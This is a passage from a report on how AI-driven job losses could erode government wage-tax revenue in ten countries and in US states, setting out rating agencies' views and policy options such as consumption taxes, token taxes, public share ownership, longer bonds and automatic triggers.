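Britain is the exception, because its output grew while hand workers lost their livelihoods. Its very large debt became manageable, which supports the optimists on solvency. But Britain didn't depend on taxing wages, spent little on workers displaced by machines, and had at least eighty years to reduce its debt. A modern government that gets half its revenue from wages and has to answer to displaced voters can't copy that policy.

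Higher output worldwide also doesn't guarantee higher revenue in every country. Synthetic nitrogen made fertilizer cheaper and farms more productive around the world, but the profits went to chemical companies in Germany and elsewhere, and Chile lost the revenue from its nitrate tax. A country that sells office work to foreigners could lose revenue in a similar way. But it could also use AI to make its own businesses more productive, whereas cheaper fertilizer could hardly have helped Chile's businesses on the same scale.

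Most of these shocks eventually passed. House prices recovered in Ireland, oil prices rose for Russia, and Finland found new export markets. Creditors who waited had good reason to expect revenue to return. Chile's nitrate revenue never did, and neither would the tax revenue from wages if that income moved permanently to AI. Lenders would then be waiting for the state to introduce a new tax rather than for a recovery.

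## Which states are most exposed?

The most exposed governments depend heavily on wage taxes, have large debts and can tax few AI profits. Of the ten countries compared here, France fits that description best. The United States has similar weaknesses, but most of the leading AI companies are based there. India and the Philippines collect little tax from wages and are exposed mainly through their service exports.

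Exposure means how much a government could lose if AI replaced many workers quickly. It doesn't indicate how likely that is.

### Six measures of exposure

The share of revenue that comes from wages determines how much of the budget is at risk. The size of the tax system also matters, because a government that taxes lightly has less revenue to lose relative to GDP.

The share of jobs that AI can do affects how much of that revenue might disappear. The IMF estimates that 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI (cited in Bove, *Before AI gains materialize*, 2026). In India the figure is closer to a quarter, because many people farm or do manual work. Exposed jobs won't necessarily be lost, and the IMF expects AI to make the worker more productive in about half of those in rich countries.

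A loss of revenue could become dangerous sooner for a government with high debt and a large gross financing need. A government that has to sell bonds worth 40% of GDP every year depends more on investors' confidence than one that sells 10%.

The currency of the debt determines whether the government's own central bank can help in a panic.

A government can replace lost wage taxes more easily if it can tax the profits from AI. Those profits include the earnings of local AI developers and chipmakers, the money local businesses save by using AI, and residents' gains on foreign shares.

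Finally, a country that exports labor can lose foreign income and tax revenue at the same time, and its currency may then fall.

Combining the six measures into one score would mean deciding, for example, how many points of debt are as bad as borrowing in dollars. Any choice of weights would be arbitrary, and a slightly different choice could reorder the countries.

### Ten countries compared

The 2023 tax figures for the eight rich countries come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). "Wage taxes" here means personal income tax plus social security contributions. Figures marked ≈ are rounded estimates.

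| | Wage taxes (% of tax revenue) | Wage taxes (% of GDP) | Corporate tax (% of tax revenue) | Debt 2026 (% of GDP) | Currency of debt | AI profits within reach | Labor exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.5 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 126 | Own | Large | Small |
| United Kingdom | 49.3 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 104 | Own | Small | Professional services |
| France | 54.7 | 24.0 | 5.4 | 118 | Euro | Small | Small |
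| Greece | 44.3 | 17.2 | 7.4 | ≈140 | Euro | Very small | Small |
| Slovakia | 53.4 | 18.7 | 10.3 | ≈62 | Euro | Very small | Small |
| Japan | 57.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 | 204 | Own | Medium | Small |
| South Korea | 49.0 | 13.2 | 14.4 | ≈55 | Own | Large (chips) | Small |
| Ireland | 46.7 | 9.9 | 21.5 | ≈33 | Euro | Large (foreign companies) | Small |
| India | ≈20 | ≈4 | ≈17 | 83 | Own | Small | Software, ≈6% of GDP |
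| Philippines | ≈30 | ≈5 | ≈20 | ≈60 | Own; about a third foreign | Very small | Outsourcing, ≈8% of GDP |

The table leaves out the share of jobs exposed to AI because estimates for rich countries are fairly similar, and the differences between them matter less than how many of those jobs AI will replace.

The wage tax figures are too high for some countries because they include personal income tax on dividends, capital gains and pensions. The overstatement is probably largest in the United States, where investors pay a lot of tax on capital gains. It is smaller in Slovakia, where social contributions, which fall mostly on pay, bring in four-fifths of the total. In its latest statistics, the OECD (2025) separated these kinds of income in 29 countries for the first time.

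Wage taxes make up a larger share of government revenue in the United States than in the other countries compared here, but France collects the most relative to GDP. If each country lost a tenth of its wage tax revenue, France would lose 2.4% of GDP a year, Japan and Slovakia 1.9%, the United States 1.6%, South Korea 1.3% and India only about 0.4%.

Corporate tax could replace lost wage taxes more easily in some countries than in others. To make up for losing a tenth of wage tax revenue, France would have to double its corporate tax receipts. The United States would need 74% more, South Korea 34% and Ireland 22%. These illustrative figures ignore any other taxes that would rise with AI growth.

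Consumption taxes partly protect revenue when wages shrink. They make up 41% of tax revenue in Greece, 34% in Slovakia and 30% in Britain, but only 17% in the United States.

Some governments also have more room than others to raise taxes. France already collects 43.5% of GDP in taxes, the second-highest share in the OECD. Slovakia, Japan and Greece increased their tax revenue by more than 7% of GDP between 2010 and 2024, the largest increases in the group. They have shown they can raise taxes, but they may have used up much of the public's tolerance for further increases.

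### The United States and Europe

The United States would be one of the most exposed countries if the AI companies were based elsewhere. It has a large debt, no value-added tax and heavy refinancing needs. About a third of the federal debt that investors hold matures within a year, so the Treasury has to raise roughly 40% of GDP annually to repay that debt and fund the deficit.

Hosting the AI industry lets Washington tax the companies' profits, their employees' pay and many of their shareholders' gains. Bove reports that Moody's expects about $3 trillion of investment related to data centers over five years, and that a large part of it will go to the United States.

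Congress would still have to tax those profits effectively. The United States raises about 2.2% of GDP from corporate tax at all levels of government, less than Britain, Japan or South Korea. So part of its advantage is revenue it could collect but does not yet.

Most European governments tax labor heavily and buy AI from abroad. Europe has some suppliers of its own, including the French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Britain has Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, but its owner is American.

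How much revenue a state loses depends heavily on where the profits go. Bastani and colleagues calculate tax rates of 39% on labor and 27% on capital in France, and 38% and 9% in Slovakia. Suppose income equal to 5% of GDP moves from wages to profits. If the profits stay in the country, France loses revenue equal to about 0.6% of GDP and Slovakia almost 1.5%. If they go to foreign companies that neither country can tax, both lose about 1.9%. French capital taxes therefore recover most of the lost revenue when the profits stay in France, but hardly any when they go to an AI supplier in California.

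Slovakia's lower debt would give it more time to change its tax system. Its large car industry may also protect it for a while, since software alone can't do assembly work.

Greece has more debt than France as a share of GDP, but it is less exposed to the bond market in the next few years. It owes most of the money to euro area rescue funds and other official lenders, at low interest rates and with repayment spread over decades, so a rise in yields would affect its budget slowly. Its debt ratio has also been falling quickly.

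Britain has its own currency, and its government bonds run for about 14 years on average, more than twice as long as US Treasuries. But about a quarter of those bonds pay interest linked to inflation, so the government can't easily inflate its debt away. Britain also exports many legal, financial and consulting services. AI can already do part of that work, so Britain shares some of India's exposure, though British firms could also use AI to win more foreign clients.

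### South Korea and Japan

Asian technology exporters are in a better position than most of Europe. In *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*, Kurtenbach (2026) reports that IMF head Kristalina Georgieva named China, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries benefiting from the AI boom, which she said was bypassing most others. She added that AI's demand for energy was raising the price of fuel, fertilizer and food. Countries without an AI industry can therefore face higher import bills before they see any benefit from the boom.

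South Korea can tax its memory chip makers' profits at home. It also has fairly low debt and collects less tax on wages as a share of GDP than most rich countries.

However, chip profits are an unstable source of revenue. South Korea's tax revenue fell from 29.7% of GDP in 2022 to 25.3% in 2024, according to the OECD. Most of the 2024 decline came from lower corporate tax receipts, after a slump in memory chips caused heavy losses at Samsung and SK Hynix in 2023. The two-year fall of 4.4% of GDP was more than three times what South Korea would lose if its wage tax revenue fell by a tenth.

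The South Korean government is also investing in the industries it taxes. Moody's says the country's new sovereign wealth fund plans to spend 5.7% of GDP over five years, almost all of it on high technology such as AI and chips. If demand for AI collapsed, the state could lose corporate tax revenue and investment income together. If AI instead replaced workers faster than expected, chip sales would probably be strong, and the extra corporate tax would cover at least some of the lost wage taxes. South Korea is therefore better protected against an AI boom that destroys jobs than against an AI bust.

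Japan has by far the largest debt in the table and gets 57% of its tax revenue from wage taxes. But it has its own currency, and its central bank holds nearly half of the government's bonds. Japan also sells equipment and materials to chipmakers.

Its shrinking workforce may make AI less disruptive than elsewhere. When a company uses AI to replace an employee who has retired, nobody loses a job. The government loses the tax a successor would have paid, but in an aging country the company may not have found a successor. In that case, AI preserves output, and the government gains some tax on profits and consumption.

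Rising interest rates are a larger danger for Japan than falling wage taxes. With debt at about 200% of GDP, a lasting increase of one percentage point in the average interest rate eventually costs the government 2% of GDP a year, slightly more than it would lose if wage tax revenue fell by a tenth.

### Ireland's few large taxpayers

Ireland gets 21.5% of its tax revenue from corporate tax, nearly twice the OECD average of 11.9%. Ten companies, mostly American technology and drug firms, pay more than half of that corporate tax. Corporate tax receipts have grown about sevenfold since the property crash, to roughly €28 billion in 2024, not counting back taxes that a European court ordered Apple to pay.

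On paper, Ireland's tax system looks ideal for an AI transition because it already collects a lot from technology companies' profits. If these companies use AI to replace workers around the world and book the additional profits in Ireland, Irish revenue could rise while other governments' revenue falls.

But profits from patents and software can leave Ireland more easily than factories or workers can. A change in American tax law could make moving them worthwhile, or one of the largest taxpayers could lose its market to an AI competitor that books its profits elsewhere. The Irish government would have little control over either.

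If Ireland lost half of its corporate tax revenue, its total tax revenue would fall by about 11%, or 2.3% of GDP. The share of GDP understates the burden, because multinationals' profits inflate Irish GDP. The government prefers a measure of national income that removes much of this distortion and is a little over half the size of GDP. The loss would be about 4% of this national income, and Ireland's debt is around 60% of it, compared with 33% of GDP.

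The multinationals also employ many of Ireland's best-paid workers. If one of these companies replaced its Irish staff with AI but continued to book profits in Ireland, the government would lose the workers' income tax but keep the corporate tax. If the company left altogether, the government would lose both.

Ireland has started to put part of its corporate tax revenue into savings funds. That makes it safer than it was in 2007.

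### India and the Philippines

Poorer countries generally depend less on wage taxes and more on corporate tax. Across 135 jurisdictions, corporate tax averaged 17.3% of tax revenue in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). India fits this pattern. Most of its workers earn too little to pay income tax, so even large job losses would directly cost the government only a modest share of its revenue.

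The workers who do pay income tax are concentrated in work AI can do. A software engineer in Bengaluru may pay more income tax than dozens of shop assistants combined. Losing these jobs would therefore reduce tax revenue more than losing the same number of other jobs, though the loss would still be smaller than in Europe.

India and the Philippines could both suffer more from a fall in service exports and the higher interest rates that might follow. This is especially true of the Philippines, since India has a larger public debt but owes nearly all of it in rupees.

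### American states would have to cut first

Congress can let the federal deficit grow in a bad year, while nearly every American state has to balance its operating budget, though it can borrow for roads and buildings. When revenue falls, a state can use its reserves for a while, but then it has to raise taxes or cut spending on schools, universities and health care.

State and local governments employ around 20 million people, so their cuts can deepen a downturn. After the 2008 financial crisis, they eliminated more than half a million jobs. In an AI transition, they could lay off teachers and nurses because software has replaced the programmers and lawyers whose taxes paid for those jobs.

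California gets about two-thirds of its general revenue from personal income tax. The top 1% of earners pay around 40% of that tax, and more in years when share prices rise sharply. The state taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, so its revenue follows the stock market closely. Income tax receipts fell by about a quarter in the 2022–23 fiscal year, after technology shares slumped, even though employment in the state was growing.

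New York also gets more than half of its tax revenue from personal income tax. Wall Street supplies about a fifth of the state's tax revenue, much of it through bonuses. Many bankers and analysts do work that AI is already taking over, but if AI made banks more profitable, the remaining employees might earn larger bonuses.

Suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, including $60 billion from income tax, and the top 1% pay 40% of that income tax. If their payments fall by a third and everyone else's fall by 5%, the state loses $9.8 billion, almost a tenth of its budget. It has to close that gap, usually within a year or two. The federal government could borrow the same amount with hardly any effect on its debt ratio.

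California is partly protected because many AI employees and shareholders live there. If an AI boom put other programmers out of work, the state could still collect a great deal of tax from stock sales. The worst case for the state would be if AI shares crashed while companies kept replacing workers. New York has fewer AI shareholders to tax, and states with neither a large AI industry nor a financial center would have the least protection. Texas and Florida don't tax wages, so they would lose revenue mainly when displaced workers bought less or when property values fell.

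S&P Global Ratings' *U.S. States 2026 Outlook* (2025) expected that states' own actions would keep their credit stable despite growing challenges, and most states' revenue was close to forecast early in the 2026 fiscal year. It also warned of volatility from tax cuts and from "conformity," which means copying federal tax rules. A state that follows the new federal rules on investment deductions collects less corporate tax for a few years.

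Cities face a different risk, because they depend heavily on property tax. According to the Moody's analysis in Investment Executive's *The scariest prompt is an AI bubble popping*, if AI share prices fell sharply, office buildings would lose value and cities with many technology companies would pay more to borrow. Offices could also lose value if AI succeeded and companies needed fewer employees.

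The federal government has helped states through earlier crises. In 2021 Congress gave state, local and other governments $350 billion in pandemic aid. If it gave similar aid in an AI transition, federal debt would rise to cover the states' lost revenue.

### What the rating agencies expect

The credit rating agency Moody's warned in February 2026 that lost labor taxes "could offset or exceed other AI-related tax gains." It also wrote that heavily indebted governments might have to choose between borrowing more for AI infrastructure and joining the boom later.

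Fitch raised a similar concern in the middle of the year. It expects AI to make businesses more efficient but sees a risk of "eroding tax bases, especially in developed markets," according to ANI's *AI driving credit risk, may threaten jobs and tax revenues*. This is consistent with the table, where rich countries collect several times as much from wages as India or the Philippines, as a share of GDP.

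Moody's also considered a more extreme future in September 2025, writing that artificial general intelligence, which it regarded as a fundamental break from current technology, could cause mass job losses and weaken government revenue (summarized in BasisPoint Insight's *Moody’s Warns AI Could Redefine Sovereign and Corporate Credit by 2030*). It put the probability of that outcome by 2030 at 10%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Rewrite Rules of Business and Credit Markets, Moody’s Says*. Moody's thought it would require breakthroughs in areas such as long-term planning. AI systems have become much better at long tasks since then, so the estimate may be too low.

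Egan-Jones, a smaller American rating agency, is far more certain. The firm considers it almost inevitable that AI will wipe out white-collar jobs and upend the economy, according to *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated* (Landymore, 2026).

The larger rating agencies don't expect a fiscal crisis next year. In November, Moody's forecast that steady growth, partly from AI investment, would let governments keep their debt burdens stable in 2027. It named India and the Philippines as potentially the most exposed emerging markets but found "no current clear illustration" of higher productivity or job losses there, according to Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026). Moody's does expect India's debt to grow, more from interest than from new deficits.

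Now Finance's *【惠譽】警告全球經濟面對AI等潛在風險* (2026) reports that Fitch has a neutral outlook for governments in 2027 but expects higher bond yields than in 2026, which would put more pressure on heavily indebted countries. Fitch also lists AI shares and investment among the risks. S&P's December warning was mainly about the cost of the AI build-out. EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reports that S&P expects weaker borrowers to pay more for credit in 2027 and to lose access to it sooner if markets worsen.

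In their outlooks for 2027, the agencies focus on the danger that AI will disappoint investors. They also warn about lost wage taxes, but in a later period when AI works very well. A government such as South Korea's is more vulnerable if AI disappoints investors, while one such as France's is more vulnerable to losing wage taxes.

Ratings might also react late to a revenue gap. *Ratings, Debt, and Deficits* (Blanchard, Leigh and Mishra, 2026) compares actual ratings with those implied by a simple model of government debt. It finds that actual ratings give far more weight to existing debt, relative to forecast primary balances, than the model does. It also finds that ratings understate the effect of r minus g, and that countries with the same debt and forecasts can have extremely different ratings.

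As the debt-limit formula showed, a permanent loss of wage taxes can greatly reduce how much a government can repay before the loss adds much to its debt. An agency that looked mostly at the debt ratio would see little change at first.

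## What can governments do before the revenue gap opens?

A government can borrow until AI profits bring in enough tax, change its taxes in advance, or arrange insurance that costs little unless the gap appears.

Borrowing to cover a temporary revenue gap is cheap. If a government borrows an extra 1% of GDP a year for five years, and the interest rate on its debt is one percentage point above the growth rate, it can hold its debt ratio steady afterward with an extra surplus of only 0.05% of GDP a year. Cutting spending during mass layoffs to avoid that debt would probably do more harm. But if the revenue loss is permanent, borrowing only postpones the problem, so even a government that plans to borrow needs a believable plan for new revenue.

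### Which taxes should come first?

Korinek and Lockwood divide the AI transition into two stages. In the first, machines take over more of the work, but people still do nearly all the consuming. In the second, AI systems might run businesses by themselves and reinvest most of their earnings in more data centers and power plants, so taxes on wages and household spending would not reach those earnings.

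For the first stage, they recommend moving from taxes on wages to taxes on consumption. In their model, a constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. When wages shrink, the government still collects from the owners of capital as they spend. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend the money.

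A value-added tax also works for countries that import AI, since it applies where the customer lives. If the tax covers household spending worth 40% of GDP, each percentage point raises 0.4% of GDP, so less than two points would replace the 0.75% of GDP that the government loses in the earlier illustration. But rich shareholders save much of their income, so some of the revenue would not arrive until they spent it. Poorer households would pay a larger share of their income than richer ones, unless the government sent some of the money back to them.

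Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead with a project. Suppose a company needs an 8% return to build a data center and expects 20%. A tax on part of the extra 12 points wouldn't stop it from building, but a tax on the first 8 might. Rents are hard to recognize, because a 20% return may only compensate for the risk that the data center would fail. A government that taxes successful projects without giving relief for failed ones discourages risky investment.

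In theory, a profit tax can fall only on rents if companies may deduct their investments immediately but can't deduct interest. The United States allows immediate deductions for most equipment and also lets companies deduct much of their interest, which can turn the tax on debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Congress could raise revenue by limiting interest deductions, which would deter fewer worthwhile investments than raising the tax rate. But immediate deductions delay revenue, so a well-designed tax on rents may raise money too late to fill an early gap.

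Korinek and Lockwood warn against taxing AI that businesses use to produce other things. Suppose AI can do a task for $100 and older software can do it for $105. A 10% tax raises the price of AI to $110, so the company chooses the older software. The government collects nothing, and the task costs $5 more than necessary. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a tax on AI hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would tax a consumer's chatbot subscription but exempt a factory's AI system. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, which the article discloses.)

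The argument is weaker when the alternative to AI is a worker. If the company pays someone $105 instead of buying AI for $100, the government collects about $30 in tax on the wages. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on machines might usefully steer inventors toward tools that help workers, as long as human labor still has considerable value.

The proposal for the later stage is to tax AI capital directly. In its simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year and depends on how impatient people are to consume, not on how productive the AI is.

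### Taxes on robots, computing power and tokens

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on what AI companies use or sell would raise money before they make a profit.

| Tax on | Revenue | Speed | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Small, since software does most of the work AI is taking over now | Slow, because lawmakers must first define a robot | Redesign the machine |
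| Computing hardware | Substantial during a construction boom, then less | Fairly fast | Build data centers abroad |
| Data center electricity | Very small at proposed rates | Fast, because utilities already measure it | Run the models abroad |
| Tokens or AI sales | Small now, but grows with AI use | Fast, because AI companies already meter use | Run a free model on one's own computers |

The South Korean policy often called the first robot tax was a cut to a tax credit for companies that invested in automation, as Faivre and Cen note. Cutting an existing tax break avoids some of the trouble of defining a new tax.

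Another weakness of compute taxes is that their base shrinks when developers learn to train models with less computing power, as Gordon and Patel explain. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, adds that such a tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little to protect the tax base.

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill to tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar told DealBook that using two measures would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token (TaxProf Blog).

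A business that runs an open-weight model itself would owe the tax only when it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. That use would be hard to prove against a company that simply stops hiring.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favors token taxes because a government can charge them where people use AI, regardless of where the data center is. This would help countries that import AI, though the United States might treat the tax like a digital services tax and threaten tariffs.

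None of these taxes would raise much at the rates now under discussion. The sponsor of a bill to charge data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters. That is less than a thousandth of the federal deficit. To replace revenue equal to 0.75% of American GDP, about $240 billion a year, a 3% tax on AI sales would require $8 trillion in annual sales. At 10%, a rate that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo says his company would accept, the tax would still require $2.4 trillion in sales.

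Gordon and Patel conclude that no such tax is likely to change the path of the federal debt much, which is one reason they prefer stronger taxes on capital income in general. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper also suggests higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, along with "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labor, according to CFO Dive. The paper gives no rates and doesn't explain how governments would collect the money, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that accompanies the paper, calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

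Price and Suresh want the government to rely more on corporate and excise taxes. They would also consider regulation, a special tax or even nationalization if a few companies make enormous profits. They add that the government may have to support overall spending if cheap AI causes deflation, but should do so cautiously because of its debt.

Corporate rates would have to double to match the tax on labor, by their calculation, but replacing the revenue lost in a moderate shift takes a much smaller increase. In the earlier illustration, where the labor share falls by five points, raising the capital tax from 15% to 16.7% makes up the loss. This works if the profits are at home and the government can collect the tax, which is difficult. Ramzanali cites figures showing that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

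### Public ownership of AI companies

A government that owns shares receives part of the profits without having to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood regard this as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little but the government still collects wage taxes. If AI takes over the economy, the shares should gain value as wage tax revenue disappears.

Dynan and colleagues see two other advantages. Companies avoid tax to have more money for their shareholders, so a public shareholder would benefit too. And a future Congress could lower a tax rate more easily than give away a fund.

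Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year (Reason, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, 2026). The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. OpenAI's paper suggests a gentler version, partly funded by AI companies, that would buy a range of assets and pay the returns directly to citizens (Fortune, 2026). Those payments might reduce the need for other benefits, but they wouldn't replace the treasury's lost revenue.

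A fund that starts small can't fill an early gap. Suppose a government puts 0.5% of GDP into the fund each year, the fund earns 5% a year, and, for simplicity, GDP doesn't grow. Once the gap opens, the government spends 4% of the fund's value each year.

| Years of saving | Size of fund (% of GDP) | Annual payout (% of GDP) | Share of a 0.75% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.11 | 15% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.25 | 34% |
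| 22 | 19.3 | 0.77 | 103% |

Even if an AI boom doubled the value of the five-year fund, the payout would cover less than a third of the gap. The government could instead spend the whole fund, which would last about four years. That would help temporarily, but using the same money to repay debt and borrowing again later would help nearly as much, with less risk. Starting late also means buying shares at prices that already include the expected profits. If AI shares triple before the fund begins, the same money will buy a third as many.

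Taking existing shares, as Sanders proposes, would create a large fund at once. If the companies were worth $3 trillion, the fund would hold $1.5 trillion and could spend $60 billion a year, a quarter of the $240 billion gap. It would have to sell shares to do so, since unprofitable companies rarely pay dividends. Investors might also fear a second such tax, even if Congress promised not to impose one, and put less money into American AI companies.

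A government could also borrow to buy shares. Dynan and colleagues describe this as a leveraged bet, similar to one that Japan's government has made over the past few decades. The strategy would make money as long as the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. But if AI shares crashed, the government would still owe the full debt while its shares were worth much less, probably in the same year that its capital gains tax revenue fell.

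### Longer bonds, reserves and credit lines

Selling longer bonds gives a treasury more time before it has to borrow again. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and pays half a percentage point more on half of its debt to extend the maturities. This costs 0.25% of GDP a year but cuts the amount it must refinance each year from, say, 30% of GDP to 15%. If yields then jump by three percentage points, its interest bill rises by 0.45% of GDP in the first year instead of 0.9%.

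Governments can lock in interest rates by selling long-term bonds. Britain has long sold many of them, and Austria sold a 100-year bond in 2020 at a yield below 1%. This costs more now because yields have risen this year, but it would still save money if an AI boom pushed rates up further. If worried savers instead bought so many safe bonds that yields fell, as in Maresca's more recent model, the government would be left paying today's higher rates.

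Some governments have issued securities whose payments depend on GDP, usually after a default or restructuring, as Argentina did in 2005, Greece in 2012 and Ukraine in 2015. These securities are meant to reduce a government's payments when its economy is weak. Investors ask for a higher return in exchange, and the payment terms can cause serious problems. Ukraine's economy shrank by nearly 29% in 2022, after the Russian invasion, and grew by about 5% in 2023. That partial recovery triggered a payment of more than $600 million, which Ukraine didn't make when it came due in 2025. Argentina faced a lawsuit in London over how it had measured its growth.

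Ordinary GDP-linked bonds could be the wrong insurance for an AI transition. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP in bonds that pay one percentage point more than the growth rate. If AI raises growth from 4% to 6%, interest rises from 5% to 7% of GDP, even though the government may be collecting a smaller share of GDP in tax. Bondholders would receive the benefit that optimists expect the government to get from growth. These bonds make more sense for a country that exports office work, because its growth could fall when clients switch to AI. For the United States or South Korea, a bond that paid less when the labor share fell would fit better. AI companies' shareholders might be willing to buy it, since they would be gaining elsewhere when it paid less.

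Reserves protect a country that needs foreign currency, but holding them costs money. A government that pays 7% on its own bonds and earns 4% on $20 billion of dollar reserves loses $600 million a year. Euro area governments can hold cash for a similar purpose. Greece had about €24 billion in cash when it left its rescue program in 2018, enough to cover roughly two years of borrowing needs.

The IMF's Flexible Credit Line is much cheaper. A country with a strong record gets the right to borrow a fixed amount and pays a yearly fee of 0.15% to 0.6% of that amount if it doesn't borrow. At 0.3%, a $20 billion line would cost $60 million a year. Mexico took the first one in 2009, and Chile, Poland, Peru and Morocco have also had access. Colombia borrowed about $5.4 billion under its line in 2020, but the IMF suspended its access in 2025 as the country's public finances deteriorated. A credit line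 is therefore better protection against a sudden panic than against years of falling revenue, which could disqualify a country just when it needed the money. It is also far too small for a country like France.

### Automatic triggers

Congress could pass a tax or benefit in advance and have it take effect only when AI has done measurable damage. The rates in Casar's bill apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise with unemployment above that level. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a broader government response that would begin when unemployment stays above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. OpenAI's paper also includes automatic safety nets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start buying stock when capital's share of income passes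 a set level.

Unemployment is a poor measure of lost wage taxes. It rises in any recession, so Casar's tax on AI could go up because of an oil shock or a pandemic. It can also understate displacement, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI eliminates 2% of jobs, but unemployment rises by only one percentage point because many people leave the labor force. If unemployment started at 4.3%, it would reach 5.3%, and Schatz's response would never begin. The response also wouldn't begin if programmers all found new jobs at half the pay, although the treasury would lose a lot of tax revenue.

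The labor share measures the problem more directly, but inflation or a rebound in profits can also lower it, and statisticians revise it later. A law could reduce false alarms by triggering a response only when the labor share has been lower for several quarters and taxes withheld from pay have also dropped.

In the earlier illustration, revenue would stay steady if a rule raised the tax on capital by about a third of a percentage point for each point the labor share fell. Shareholders would see the increase coming and might sell early or move profits abroad, and a later Congress could repeal the rule. Still, even before it took effect, the rule could help by giving lenders who believed in it less reason to fear a permanent loss of revenue.

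### The case for waiting

Acting early has drawbacks if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Dynan and colleagues note that output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through many important inventions. Bloomberg Government reports that Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, doubts AI will displace workers faster than the country can cope with and thinks existing taxes on income and consumption can handle the change. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* argues that Congress should choose reforms that are sound in any scenario rather than design taxes for extreme ones.

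A badly designed tax could even widen the deficit. The CBO's rule of thumb is that productivity growth just 0.1 percentage points lower each year adds roughly $53 billion a year to the deficit, on average over a decade. If a 3% tax on AI sales slowed productivity growth that much, it would lose money until annual sales reached almost $1.8 trillion. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large.

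Waiting would also let Congress aim its policies at problems that have actually appeared, but it might then act too late. Dynan and colleagues recall the "China shock," when competition from Chinese imports eliminated many American factory jobs and much of the policy debate began only after the damage had become entrenched. If AI's gains went mostly to a few shareholders, those shareholders might also become powerful enough to block new taxes, even though, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority.

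Dynan and colleagues advise policymakers to consider measures that would be useful in several scenarios and quick to expand. Their examples are modest public purchases of shares and a small, modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The original program included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Under a similar rule without a cap, someone who went from an $80,000 job to a $50,000 one would receive $15,000 a year. At a 30% tax rate, the government would collect the same amount from the new salary. Research on the program found that wage insurance raised employment and earnings in the short run, so it could protect workers and some of the tax base whether jobs are lost to AI or to foreign trade.
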